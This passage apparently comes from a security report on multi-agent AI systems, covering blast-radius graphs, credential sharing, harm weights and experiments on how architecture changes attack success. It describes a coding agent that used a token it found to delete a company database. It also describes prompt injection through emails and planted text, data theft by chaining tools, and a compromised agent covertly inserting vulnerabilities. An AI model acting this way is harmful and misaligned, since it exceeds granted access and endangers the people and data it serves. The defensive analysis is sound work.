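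Google doesn't publish the signed document, so Enclawed relies on a manifest that it signs itself. In the Gmail example, the protection therefore comes from the company's own list of tools. A company can enforce such a list now, without waiting for its suppliers to adopt anything. The first check only warns in one of the product's two modes, so a company that wants to keep unverified servers out has to choose the strict mode.

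Metere had a language model invent ways around the checks. The software refused all 27,025 distinct tool names and all 14,378 forged documents that the model tried. These large numbers add little evidence, because the software only accepts exact matches and the model had no trusted key to sign with. A smaller set of tests was more informative because it exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which the company then fixed by tying documents to particular hosts.

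Metere concedes that the method doesn't detect what happens to a tool after admission. A tool that was read-only when the company approved it can gain write effects under the same name, and the server will still pass. How much protection the customer database has therefore depends on the kind of change:

| Change to the connector | Allowlist of tool names | Hash of each approved definition | Read-only token |
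|---|---|---|---|
| Adds `update_customer` | Blocks it | Misses it, unless the software blocks tools without an approved hash | Blocks the write |
| Adds a write option to `read_customer` | Misses it | Detects it | Blocks the write |
| Makes `read_customer` write, with the same definition | Misses it | Misses it | Blocks the write |
| Makes `read_customer` copy data to an outsider, with the same definition | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

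The read-only token works best because the database enforces it regardless of how the connector describes itself. This is a good reason to record the credential's permissions and compare them with what the tool is supposed to do. A "read-only" connector whose token can write should fail its review in March, before the publisher has changed anything.

Enforcement also creates work. If a company had 200 outside tools and they changed at the rate in *MCPEvol-Bench*, it would have 65 modified definitions to review, and each modified tool would stop working until somebody approved the change. Reviewers under that pressure may start to approve changes without reading them. Approving changes of wording automatically would reduce the work, but it would also let through changes like the extra sentence in the refund tool's description.

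An allowlist applies only to calls that pass through it. An agent that can run commands on a laptop may be able to contact a service directly unless the company also blocks that route.

The refund tool can't use a read-only token because it has to move money. The retailer could instead ask the payment provider to cap the total that the token can refund in a day. The provider's payment system would have to enforce the cap, rather than the MCP server, so that the cap would still hold if someone changed the server's code.

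## Calculating blast radius with OpenAI's three measures

A daily cap on the refund tool limits the harm that one tool can do. To estimate the harm a whole system could do, a security team has to combine the records of all its tools with the connections between its agents. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers from the maker of ChatGPT, proposes three measures for this:

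- Reachable surface: everything the agent can get to, including data, systems, actions and outside destinations.
- Effective blast radius: the harm still possible with enforced controls in place.
- Maximum completed effect: the most serious result the agent can bring about before it needs another independent decision.

The guide applies these measures to an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. The agent's reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. If a person has to approve each message, the agent can't send one by itself. But approval doesn't undo the sensitive read or close other routes by which the data could leave, so the effective blast radius is larger than it seems from the approval step alone.

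OpenAI offers the measures as a quick way to compare deployments. It gives no formula for them and no evidence about how well they predict harm in real incidents. The first two can be calculated more exactly by searching the topology diagram, and the third by doing arithmetic on the limits recorded in the inventory.

### Searching the diagram

Treat the diagram as a directed graph whose nodes are agents and systems. Draw an arrow from each agent to every system its tools can read or change, and to every agent it can give a task. Draw another from each system to any system that it changes automatically. Then, for an agent a,

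reach(a) = every system that a directed path from a leads to

effective reach(a) = the same, after deleting every arrow that an enforced control blocks.

The following customer service system is invented. Its five agents have these connections:

| Agent | Can delegate to | Systems its own tools reach |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Planner | Mailbox |
| Planner | Research, Billing, Records | None |
| Research | None | Public web and company wiki, through one HTTP tool |
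| Billing | None | Payments, customer database |
| Records | None | Customer database |

Intake reads customer email and passes tasks to Planner. Research's HTTP tool requests any web address the agent gives it. Billing and Records can both change the customer database, and any change automatically updates the shipping system and the data warehouse, where the company keeps copies of its data for analysis.

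Suppose an attacker compromises Intake with a malicious email. A breadth-first search starts at Intake, visits everything one arrow away, then everything two arrows away, and so on, skipping anything it has already visited:

| Arrows from Intake | Agents found | Systems found | Systems so far |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Planner | Mailbox | 1 |
| 2 | Research, Billing, Records | None | 1 |
| 3 | None | Web, wiki, payments, customer database | 5 |
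| 4 | None | Shipping, data warehouse | 7 |

An inventory of only Intake's own tools would show one system. Delegation raises the total to five, and automatic triggers raise it to seven.

Parisel (2026) proposes a similar calculation in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, defining an agent's "effective autonomy" as all the actions assigned to that agent and to every agent it can influence, directly or through others. Running the search from each of n agents takes on the order of n³ steps at worst, or about 8 million for 200 agents, so a team could easily repeat the calculation whenever a connection changes.

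### Which controls remove an arrow

Now suppose the company blocks Planner from giving Billing any task that began with an email. Deleting that arrow removes payments and leaves six systems. The customer database remains because Records can reach it too. Other controls would give different totals:

| Control on tasks that begin with an email | Systems Intake can still reach |
|---|---:|
| None | 7 |
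| Planner can't delegate to Records | 7 |
| Planner can't delegate to Billing | 6 |
| Billing and Records can read the customer database but not change it | 5 |
| Planner can't delegate to Billing or Records | 3 |

Blocking Records alone doesn't change the total, because Billing provides another route to the same database. Making the database read-only removes shipping and the warehouse from the total without altering any connection between agents, because those two systems react only to database changes.

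The calculation should omit an arrow only if software outside the model enforces the block. An instruction telling Planner not to involve Billing wouldn't count, and neither would a written division of work. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies agents that are each recorded as responsible for certain resources, but whose platform gives them all wider permissions. Process and convention maintain the division, so an agent can cross it without prompt injection or a stolen credential. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* recommends assuming that attackers have already breached the model and relying on controls outside it.

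The block on email tasks also needs a way to tell where a task came from. OpenAI describes a token that the company creates with each task and ties to whoever started it. The agent's software exchanges this token for narrower, short-lived credentials as the work proceeds. In the invented system, the service that issues credentials could refuse them to Billing for any task that Intake started, regardless of how Planner described the task.

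Even enforced controls often block only part of a connection. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and raise the rent payment. This requires the agent to update standing order 7, but an attacker has planted text in the notice to make it update standing order 6 and redirect that money. Both calls use the same tool, so a control that checks only the tool's name has to block both or allow both.

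The researchers measured how much unnecessary access such controls leave open. For 97 harmless tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, they generated calls that the task didn't need and recorded which ones each control would allow. They gave each call c a weight w(c) for the harm it could do and calculated

leakage = total weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ total weight of all the unneeded calls.

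An allowlist of the tool names required for each task had a leakage of 35.5% and left open 99 of the benchmark's 609 attacks. Five existing defences, in their ordinary configurations, had leakages between about 8% and 30%. A list of exact permitted arguments had a leakage of only 0.2%, but the researchers wrote it from the known solutions, which a company wouldn't have in advance.

So a team that deletes a whole arrow because a control exists will usually delete too much. It's safer to split the arrow by what the control permits, for example into "refund the original card" and "pay any account", and delete only the part the control blocks. Controls that ask a language model for a decision need even more caution, because Sharma and colleagues found that the same question can get a different answer when asked again. OpenAI says such advisory checks should never be the only protection against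 an effect that must not happen automatically.

Muruaga proposes a design in which reach can't grow through delegation at all. At each step, software outside the agents gives the next agent only those permissions that are both in its own role and in the set passed to it:

permissions of agent i = permissions of agent i − 1 ∩ role of agent i.

If email tasks started with permission to use only the mailbox, the wiki and the customer database, Billing couldn't make a payment during one, even if its own role allowed payments. Muruaga also gives each chain a harm budget, and each agent inherits what earlier agents have left of it. He proves that the set of resources within reach never grows from one step to the next. The software behaved as expected in 99 test chains of two to eight steps. But the proof covers only the permissions that agents hold, so a permitted database change could still trigger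 shipping.

### Shared credentials as hidden connections

Suppose the wiki requires a login, and an engineer in a hurry sets up Research's HTTP tool to run under Billing's service account, an account meant for software rather than a person. The payments system accepts that account, so Research can now successfully send requests to the payments system's web address. Intake can therefore reach payments through Research, even though the block between Planner and Billing is still in force, and the total is back to seven.

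A diagram of agents and their intended tools wouldn't show this, because nobody gave Research a payment tool and Billing never receives a task. The payments system's log would attribute the request to Billing. This is an example of a confused deputy, a component that an attacker tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) applies the term to agents that use their users' privileges in this way.

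A team can find these connections by grouping the tools in its inventory by credential and listing every system that would accept each credential. It then draws an arrow to each of those systems from any general-purpose tool that uses the credential and can reach the system over the network. HTTP tools, browsers and command shells all need these arrows because the agent chooses where they connect. A tool that can only look up exchange rates is less of a concern under the same account, as long as nobody changes its code.

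The search can also start from a credential. Someone who copied the credential for Billing's service account could reach payments, the customer database and the wiki, and changes to the database would trigger shipping and the warehouse. That is five systems, compared with seven for Intake. But the attacker would work from their own computer, as the Drift attackers did, so blocks between agents and limits in the agents' software wouldn't apply. The team therefore needs to calculate blast radius both for an attacker who can influence an agent and for one who has its credentials.

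OpenAI advises against shared and long-lived credentials for agents and recommends credentials that expire soon and work only for one task and one destination. A separate wiki login would again remove Research's arrow to payments. Blocking one connection is not enough if another credential gives access to the same place. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* reports that an employee's assistant used a new access token to reach internal pages after the approved connection had blocked access to them.

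### Returned results as influence edges

The searches so far have followed delegation, tools and automatic triggers, but not the results that agents return. Research can't delegate to anyone, so a search that starts there finds only the web and the wiki. But Planner reads what Research returns, so if a malicious web page has compromised Research, its report can contain instructions for Planner.

Adding an influence edge from Research to Planner increases Research's reach from two systems to seven. Planner can delegate to Billing and Records, which brings the total to six, and it reports back to Intake, which adds the mailbox. The block on email tasks would keep payments out of reach when the task began with an email, but not when an employee started it.

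Parisel handles this by treating every communication link between agents as two-way, since even a channel meant only for delegation can carry influence back in the results. This is a sensible default, but in the invented system it means that all five agents can reach all seven systems, so the total no longer helps a team decide which agent to examine first. A better guide is whether an agent reads text that outsiders can write, as Intake and Research do. Experiments have to measure how often such text spreads from one agent to another.

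To keep the graph manageable, Parisel retains a connection only if it could link actions that are far enough apart in the company's structure, such as a finance action and an engineering one. The company decides how far is enough. Parisel acknowledges that even if every direct link is below this threshold, longer paths could still cross the same boundary. It therefore seems safer to search the complete graph and then use the distances to rank the results.

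Agents can also influence each other through stored data. Suppose Records copies text from an attacker's email into a customer's record. A week later, an employee asks Billing for a refund, and Billing reads the record. The attacker's text is then in the context of an agent that can make payments, and the block doesn't apply because an employee started this task. The count is six systems for one task, but seven over several tasks. The graph can represent this with an arrow from each system to every agent that reads it. Muruaga's software might not detect the connection, because it keeps a separate history for each session.

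### Testing reads and sends together

Counting systems doesn't show what happens when an agent combines them. In the invented system, Records can read the customer database and Research can send requests to any web address. Neither agent can steal customer data alone, but they can together if Planner puts the data from Records into a task for Research.

This is why a sensitive read and an external send need to be tested together. Separate tests would show only an authorised agent looking up a customer, which is its job, and a request to an ordinary website.

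*ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a case with two tools, one that queries a database and one that updates projects on GitHub. Both pass a review that rejects any tool able to both read sensitive data and send it outside, because each does only one of these. The software blocks the workflow only when an agent tries to query the database and then update GitHub. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, describe a similar attack that needs one tool to bring in outside text, another to read private data and a third to send data out. In their survey of 1,360 MCP servers, 27.2% had at least one tool that the attack could use. Because the three tools can come from different servers, a company that reviewed each server separately could still install a dangerous combination for the same agent.

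There is evidence that models do make these combinations. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) paired skills that find a target with skills that act on one. Up to 33.6% of the combined runs harmfully changed the test environment, compared with almost none when the skills ran alone.

Most pairs don't need testing, which saves a lot of work in a large system. The invented example has seven systems, which make 7 × 6 ÷ 2 = 21 pairs. Only the mailbox, the wiki and the customer database hold data that an outsider might want and that the agents can read directly. If the web is the only way for that data to get out, there are three pairs to test. If refunds can also carry a free-text message to the recipient, payments is a second way out and there are six.

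For each pair, the team could put a harmless, unique marker in the data, send Intake an email with hidden instructions to transmit it, and check whether the marker arrives at a test address. The team should repeat the test with the marker encoded, because *MCP-38* warns that attackers can hide data in web addresses or in the name lookups that precede a connection. A filter that looks for the original text would miss data hidden in either way.

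When Muruaga removed one pair from the list of forbidden pairs, the success rate of data theft in the InjecAgent benchmark rose from 0% to 39.9%. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that software will also permit a forbidden combination if someone has labelled a tool with an external channel as having none. The rules for pairs didn't stop one of Muruaga's test attacks, which read data, wrote it somewhere else and then sent it through an internal message. A rule for that sequence of three actions stopped it.

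### How much an agent can complete without approval

Return to the version of the system in which Billing is connected. Suppose the payments system lets Billing refund up to $50 at a time and 20 times an hour without approval. The most Billing can refund is

$50 × 20 = $1,000 an hour.

This describes the danger much better than "payments is reachable", which would be equally true if the limit were $50,000. But it's a rate, and OpenAI's measure is the most the agent can complete before another decision. If the attack begins at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 8 a.m. on Monday, Billing could refund $62,000. A rule that stops all refunds after $2,000 in a day until a manager approves more would turn the rate into a daily maximum.

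The limit's effect also depends on how refunds are counted. If the count resets on the hour, an attacker could make 20 refunds at 10:59 and another 20 at 11:00. If each running copy of Billing keeps its own count, five copies could refund $5,000 an hour. As with the daily cap on the refund tool, the payments system itself has to enforce the limit. Otherwise, Research could avoid it by sending requests directly to the payments system under the shared account. OpenAI recommends putting each control as close as possible to the effect it limits.

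Commercial products offer some of these limits. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that write data require human approval by default, and administrators can restrict the values an agent may submit. Such a restriction could enforce the $50 limit but wouldn't by itself limit the number of refunds.

The check that can stop the agent also has to be independent of it. If another agent approves Planner's large refunds after reading Planner's justification, an attacker who influences Planner can influence the approval. Xie and colleagues found that advice from one skill raised the share of risky requests approved in a later decision from 15.7% to 27.0%, even though the advice gave no instruction to approve anything. A limit in the payments system or a person who sees the actual recipient and amount would be harder to influence in this way.

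Some permitted actions still need a decision for reasons that a spending limit doesn't cover. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent finds that a subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but renewing commits the company to a contract that nobody authorised the agent to sign.

A data leak could also do more harm than lost money. Research can send customer data to a website without approval, and one request could contain thousands of records. The team should therefore calculate a maximum for each kind of effect, because managers who saw only the refund figure might conclude that the worst case was $1,000 an hour.

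### Effects that can't be undone

Sharma and colleagues give more weight to actions that can't be reversed. A company can easily reverse a mistaken wiki edit, for example, but it can't recall data that an outsider has already copied. A reversible read or draft that affects only the user gets a weight of 1, and a reversible action that affects someone else gets 3. Irreversible actions get 9 if they affect only the user and 27 if they affect other people or money.

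Sharma and colleagues designed the weights for individual tool calls, but a team could apply them to the worst action an agent can cause in each system. These are illustrative ratings for the invented company:

| System | Worst action | Weight |
|---|---|---:|
| Payments | Refund money to a thief | 27 |
| Web | Send customer data to an outsider | 27 |
| Shipping | Send goods to a false address | 27 |
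| Customer database | Change a record, which staff can restore | 3 |
| Mailbox | Read an email | 1 |
| Wiki | Edit a page, which staff can restore | 1 |
| Data warehouse | Store a wrong figure, which staff can correct | 1 |

The total is 87. Blocking payments reduces the number of systems by 14% but the weighted total by 31%, to 60. The weights also show the effect of a cheaper control. If shipping waited a day before acting on a changed address, and the company told the customer about the change, most false address changes could be reversed. Shipping's weight would fall to 3 and the total to 63, almost as large a reduction as blocking payments.

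The exact weights are a matter of judgement, but when Sharma and colleagues tried six sets, the ranking of the defences they tested stayed broadly similar. A bigger problem is that a read gets a weight of 1 even if the data is sensitive, which ignores what could happen if the agent later sends it. A low total therefore doesn't replace the tests of pairs.

Whether an action is reversible can depend on how the agent performs it. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it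 found a Railway access token on the user's computer. The token gave access to the whole account, and the agent used it to delete the database with one request.

A person who deleted the database through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. The API the agent used deleted it immediately, with no way to undo it. An inventory that listed deletion as reversible because the website allowed it would therefore have been wrong for the agent.

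PocketOS had a 30-hour outage, according to Computing. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway also extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. For planning purposes, the deletion still counts as irreversible, because PocketOS couldn't undo it on its own and Railway at first told PocketOS's founder that it couldn't recover the data.

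### Errors in both directions

A reachability search treats every path as usable, so it overstates what an attacker is likely to achieve. For example, Planner might pass only an order number to Billing, which leaves little room for hidden instructions, or the model might detect the attack and refuse. Parisel describes the calculation as a conservative screen and doesn't claim that data or commands would travel along every path it finds.

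Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured a similar overcount. They examined all 211,575 possible pairs of 651 agent skills that had each passed a safety check. Software flagged 22.25% of the pairs because their combined capabilities matched a dangerous pattern, such as reading files and contacting the network. Human reviewers, with help from two language models, then checked a sample of 200 matches. After adjusting for how common each pattern was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of the matches were real risks.

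The flags are still worth reviewing, because 18.2% amounts to about 14,000 real matches that separate checks of each skill would miss. But a team should expect to discard most of what a search like this finds.

Whether anyone can use a path also depends on the model. In another part of the study, the researchers asked models to use installed skills to download a program and run it. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted the download in all 39 trials and usually tried to run the program too. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. All three could reach the same capabilities, so a company that replaces its model can change its risk considerably even if its topology diagram stays the same.

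Xie and colleagues separate these factors by defining the risk of a path as

r = a × q,

where a is the chance that the agent follows the path and q is the chance that following it causes harm. If Planner acts on a malicious email 10% of the time, and Billing then makes a wrongful refund in 30% of those cases, r is 3%. This may sound low, but an attacker can send many emails. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

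1 − (1 − 0.03)^100 ≈ 95%.

Estimates of r are useful for deciding which path to fix first. They're a poor reason to delete an arrow.

Connections missing from the diagram cause errors in the other direction. Suppose the team forgot to draw the arrow from Planner to Records. With Billing connected, the search would still find all seven systems, because Billing reaches everything that Records does. But if the company blocked Billing on email tasks and used the search to judge that new control, the search would report three systems when the true number was six.

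The token on the PocketOS user's computer was another connection that a list of the agent's tools would probably have omitted. Because the token covered the whole account, a diagram missing that one arrow would not have shown that the agent could reach everything PocketOS stored with Railway.

Omissions are usually the worse of the two errors, because a missing path may lead reviewers to approve a system they would otherwise have rejected, while a false path takes up some of their time. A team that isn't sure whether a connection exists should draw it, mark it as unconfirmed and include it in the search. Reviewers may stop reading if there are too many results, so the team can use the harm weights to decide which unconfirmed connections to check first.

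The calculation is also out of date if the records behind it are. Giving a connector a new write action, for example, adds arrows to the diagram, so the team needs to run the search again whenever a tool's approved record changes.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its tokens

During an incident, responders can use the same graph to decide what to shut down. Stopping an agent ends its current work, and revoking its credentials removes its access. OpenAI treats these as separate operations, and responders usually need both.

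Suppose they stop Billing after noticing a suspicious refund. Billing can't make any more requests, but a token it has already received may still be valid. An attacker who has copied it can keep making refunds, up to the limit of $1,000 an hour, until the token expires or someone revokes it. Shutting down the service that issues tokens would prevent new ones, but existing ones would still work.

If the responders instead revoke Billing's token and leave the agent running, the payments system will refuse new refunds. But a refund it has already accepted may still go through. Shipping may also still send goods to an address that Billing changed a minute earlier, because shipping uses its own credentials, which still work after Billing's token is revoked. Any system downstream of Billing may have work in progress, so responders can use the search results to decide where to look.

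Because Billing and Research share a service account, Research can still reach payments if responders stop Billing without revoking the account. If they revoke it, Research also loses access to the wiki, and anyone waiting for its answers will notice a failure that seems unrelated to refunds. An inventory that lists every tool using each credential would let responders predict both problems.

OpenAI recommends judging an incident's severity by its effective blast radius and its completed effect, including what has changed, what is still active and whether other deployments are exposed. The blast radius and the completed effect may differ greatly. If Billing had made only one wrongful refund, the completed effect would be $50, but an attacker who still had a valid copy of Billing's token could reach both the payments system and the customer database.

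## Experiments on how architecture changes security

A reachability search can't distinguish agents that refuse most harmful requests from agents that carry them out. Researchers have measured the difference by arranging the same tools and agents in several ways and attacking each arrangement. The experiments suggest that a security team can't yet reliably predict from diagrams which design is safest.

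### The same tools in 13 arrangements

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. They adapted three sets of harmful tasks that other researchers had written for single agents so that teams of agents could be tested on them: 100 BrowserART tasks for agents that control a web browser, 160 RedCode-Gen requests for malicious code, and 44 OS-Harm tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. In every case the attacker was the user, who simply asked for something harmful.

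The researchers compared a single agent with 12 multi-agent arrangements. They first varied the agents' roles. In some arrangements, a planner gave its plan to one executor in outline, in detail or one step at a time. In others, the planner divided the work among two, three or four specialists that each had some of the tools.

The experiments then varied the topology. In a star, a coordinator gives work to specialists that can't contact each other. In a chain, agents work in a fixed order, and each receives the previous agent's output. In a mesh, any agent can pass work to any other, and there is no coordinator. Finally, the experiments varied memory. Agents could see only their own work, both their own work and their own earlier reasoning, or everything that every agent had done.

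The tasks and the overall set of tools stayed the same, so a reachability search from the agent that received the request would have found the same systems each time. The table shows how many of the harmful tasks GPT-4o, the study's main model, completed when agents had private memory.

| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Planner and executor, outline plan | 5% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
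| Planner and executor, detailed plan | 5% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| Planner and executor, one step at a time | 3% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Star, two specialists | 38% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Star, three specialists | 27% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Star, four specialists | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain, four specialists | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

GPT-4o completed more harmful tasks than the single agent in 27 of the 36 combinations of multi-agent arrangement and environment, including the memory variants. The riskiest topology depended on the type of task. With four specialists, the star was the riskiest topology for browser tasks but the safest for coding tasks. The chain completed 68 of the 160 harmful coding tasks, compared with 28 for the star and 15 for the single agent.

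The number of specialists had no consistent effect. Going from two to four made the coding system safer, while the browser results went down and then up. The three versions with one executor would look almost identical on a diagram, since each has a planner connected to an executor, but their results on code ranged from 14.4% to 25%.

### Why the results were hard to predict

Hagag and colleagues suggest that dividing a task among agents hides its purpose. A request to send a phishing email might be split into instructions to open a page, fill in a form and click a button, none of which looks harmful to the specialist agent that receives it. In a mesh, each agent can see the whole goal and refuse, which would explain why the mesh did so well on browser tasks.

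This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for some of the results. The coordinator in a star also sees the whole request, yet it was less likely to refuse than the single agent. Refusals at the planning stage fell from 75% of browser tasks with one agent to 45% with four specialists. The mesh also did slightly worse than the star on code, although its agents could see the goal there too.

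The researchers point out that the coding chain's order (design, code, review, test) resembles ordinary engineering. A harmful request may look like a normal specification by the time it reaches the second agent. This could have been predicted beforehand, but so could the opposite result, that a review stage would make the chain safer.

Some of the differences are too small to interpret. In the desktop results, the increase from the single agent to the chain is more than threefold, but it is a change from two completed tasks to seven. An effect of two or three tasks in a hundred could also easily be a scoring error. Hagag and colleagues corrected the errors they found in an initial review, then checked 10% of the remaining logs and found discrepancies in 7% of that sample, which they also corrected.

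The evidence on memory is the weakest. On code tasks, full shared memory raised harmful completions from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star but lowered them from 20.6% to 15% in the mesh. These opposite changes suggest that memory interacts with topology, but if each result came from an independent sample of 160 tasks, gaps this large would appear by chance about one time in five or six. On browser tasks, shared memory changed the number of harmful completions by two in the star and one in the mesh. The reversal between browser and code topologies is much better supported because those gaps are far larger.

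Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed which designs were risky. Browser teams with specialists completed 95–98% of legitimate tasks, compared with 93% for the single agent. A developer comparing only these scores would have chosen a specialist team, which completed about three times as many harmful tasks.

### How much depends on the model

Hagag and colleagues repeated the browser tests with five more models. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks completed, again with private memory.

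| Model | Single agent | Star, two specialists | Star, four specialists | Chain, four specialists | Mesh, four specialists |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 38 | 31 | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 9 | 40 | 37 | 21 | 20 |
| Llama 70B | 27 | 42 | 35 | 26 | 36 |

When run as single agents, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL were nearly equally risky, and both became about four times as risky with two specialists. GPT-5.4's risk barely changed. A mesh was the safest topology for GPT-4o, but with Llama it completed as many harmful tasks as a star, so a company that chose a mesh based on the GPT-4o results would be no safer than with a star if it used Llama.

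The same group later built a framework for running such tests. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report that moving the model Qwen3-235B from a single agent to a star topology raised the attack success rate on browser tasks from 17% to 36%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 7 to 31 percentage points, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Choice of model was the largest single factor they measured.

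The GPT-5.4 results suggest that better models may well make architecture matter less for direct requests from malicious users. GPT-5.4 also completed almost none of the harmful coding tasks, reaching only 1.2% in the chain.

As single agents, GPT-5.4 completed 11.4% of the harmful desktop tasks and GPT-4o completed 4.5%. The difference seems to come from ability rather than willingness. GPT-5.4 took at least one harmful action in 20.5% of the tasks, compared with 22.7% for GPT-4o, but it finished more of what it started. It also completed 42% of the legitimate desktop tasks, compared with 2% for GPT-4o. A company that tested its system with GPT-4o could have mistaken the model's inability to finish harmful tasks for safety, then lost that protection when it upgraded.

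A different attack can also get past a model that refuses malicious users. *ORBIT* compromised one GPT-5.4 agent in a group working on software, so that it covertly tried to add vulnerabilities. With no defence in place, the attack succeeded in 72% of trials. GPT-5.4's low scores for complying with harmful requests would have been a poor guide to this risk.

### NetSafe and attackers inside the system

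An earlier project had already studied what happens when one agent in a group works for the attacker. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NetSafe*, represented a system as a directed graph

G = (V, E),

where V is the set of agents and E is the set of connections. An arrow from agent i to agent j means that j reads i's answers. These are influence edges, since nobody gives anybody else a task.

Most of the experiments used six agents running GPT-4o-mini. Each agent first answered a question alone. In nine further rounds, it read its neighbours' answers and reasons, then answered again. One agent had instructions to argue for a wrong answer. The researchers measured the other five agents' accuracy on factual statements, commonsense questions and maths problems.

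The experiment compared a chain, a cycle, a binary tree, a star and a complete graph, in which every agent reads all the others. The table gives the final accuracy for each. Its last column shows the results of repeating the factual test with Claude 3 Haiku.

| Structure | Facts | Commonsense | Maths | Facts, Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chain | 84.2% | 65.4% | 83.7% | 28.6% |
| Cycle | 78.2% | 61.4% | 83.9% | 15.1% |
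| Binary tree | 75.0% | 57.5% | 83.0% | 20.0% |
| Star | 66.8% | 53.5% | 84.8% | 9.4% |
| Complete graph | 80.4% | 58.3% | 85.8% | 18.9% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that less connected systems are safer. The chain's results on facts and commonsense support this, but the complete graph's results fit less well. It has the most connections, yet it did better than the cycle and the tree on facts and came first on maths.

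Two diagrams labelled "star" may also describe different systems. Yu and colleagues report an efficiency score of 0.833 for their star, but a plain six-agent star would score 0.667. The higher score matches a hub whose outer agents also form a ring. If they built that, the outer agents could mislead each other directly, which the specialists in Hagag and colleagues' star couldn't do.

The model mattered more than the structure here too. Groups using Claude 3 Haiku began with 76–79% accuracy on the facts, but even the chain, their best structure, ended at 28.6%, much worse than the worst structure for GPT-4o-mini.

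Replacing the model also weakened another of the paper's conclusions. When the attacker argued for social stereotypes, the GPT-4o-mini groups identified nearly all of them correctly, and Yu and colleagues describe such systems as almost impervious to this attack. But in their tests with Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy fell from about 96% to about 70%.

### Predicting harm from the graph alone

Yu and colleagues also checked whether a number calculated from the graph could rank the five structures by safety. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

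The efficiency score, which measures how easily information travels across the graph, had an average tau of 0.067 across the three kinds of question, or almost no relationship. The share of shortest paths that involve an attacker had a higher average tau, at 0.367. The researchers conclude that only practical experiments can evaluate the safety of such systems.

This slightly understates one of their results. They also calculated the attacker's eigenvector centrality, which is high when an agent is connected to other well-connected agents. The tau between this measure and accuracy was −0.90 for both facts and commonsense, meaning that accuracy was almost always lower when the attacker was more central. For maths, tau was 0.10.

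A graph measure predicted the order of the five structures for two kinds of question but not for the third, and a team using it wouldn't have known in advance whether it would work. Five structures is also a very small sample, and a direct test of position found a much smaller effect. When the researchers moved the attacker from the star's centre to its edge, accuracy on the commonsense questions rose by only about two percentage points.

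The first version of *NetSafe* (Yu, 2024) associated safety with a greater average distance from attackers. This makes sense if agents weaken a false claim as they pass it on, but if they repeat it unchanged, distance may only delay the harm.

### How errors and instructions spread

Later work gives some support to the idea that extra connections are risky. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports that more connected structures gave unsupported claims more ways to spread. *Contagion Networks* (2026) studied how agents pick up each other's preferences when they judge answers. The same three agents weakened a preference when connected in a chain but amplified it when each was connected to both of the others. This comparison is useful because only the connections changed. However, it rests on a few runs, the shifts were small, and the agents were not passing on an attacker's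 instructions.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, provide a formula that separates what the diagram shows from what it leaves out. They followed a single false claim through a group of agents. Let s_j be the chance that agent j currently accepts the claim, and β the chance that it then passes the claim to an agent that reads its output. If agent i hasn't accepted the claim, its chance of doing so in the next round is

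1 − ∏(1 − βs_j),

where the product covers every agent whose output i reads. For example, if i reads two agents that both accept the claim and β is 0.37, the chance is 1 − 0.63² ≈ 60%.

Agents can also recover, by checking a source or correcting themselves. If δ is the chance of recovery in each round, a claim that starts with few agents will initially spread when

βρ(A) > δ.

Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius, a number calculated from the pattern of connections. For five agents that all read each other, it is 4. If δ is 0.2, the claim will grow when β is 0.06 and fade when β is 0.04, even though the diagram is the same in both cases. The test describes only early growth. In a one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero, but a claim can still pass from the first agent to the last.

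The estimates from real runs were far above these invented values. Xie, Zhu and colleagues estimated β at 0.67 for a star, 0.92 for a layered system and 0.37 for a decentralised one, with recovery close to zero in all three. In the fitted model, the false claim had reached 92% to 100% of agents by the end. The lower β in the decentralised system barely reduced the spread, presumably because agents had more chances to receive the claim.

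The estimates of β also changed with the arrangement, which suggests that β isn't a fixed property of a model. A team probably can't measure it in one design and reuse the value in another.

*ValueFlow* (2026) held the graph fixed and compared agents that differed in how easily others could influence them, a difference that a topology diagram would not show. When the agents were highly susceptible, a change in the values they expressed persisted through later layers. When they weren't, the change faded quickly and sometimes shrank in the first round.

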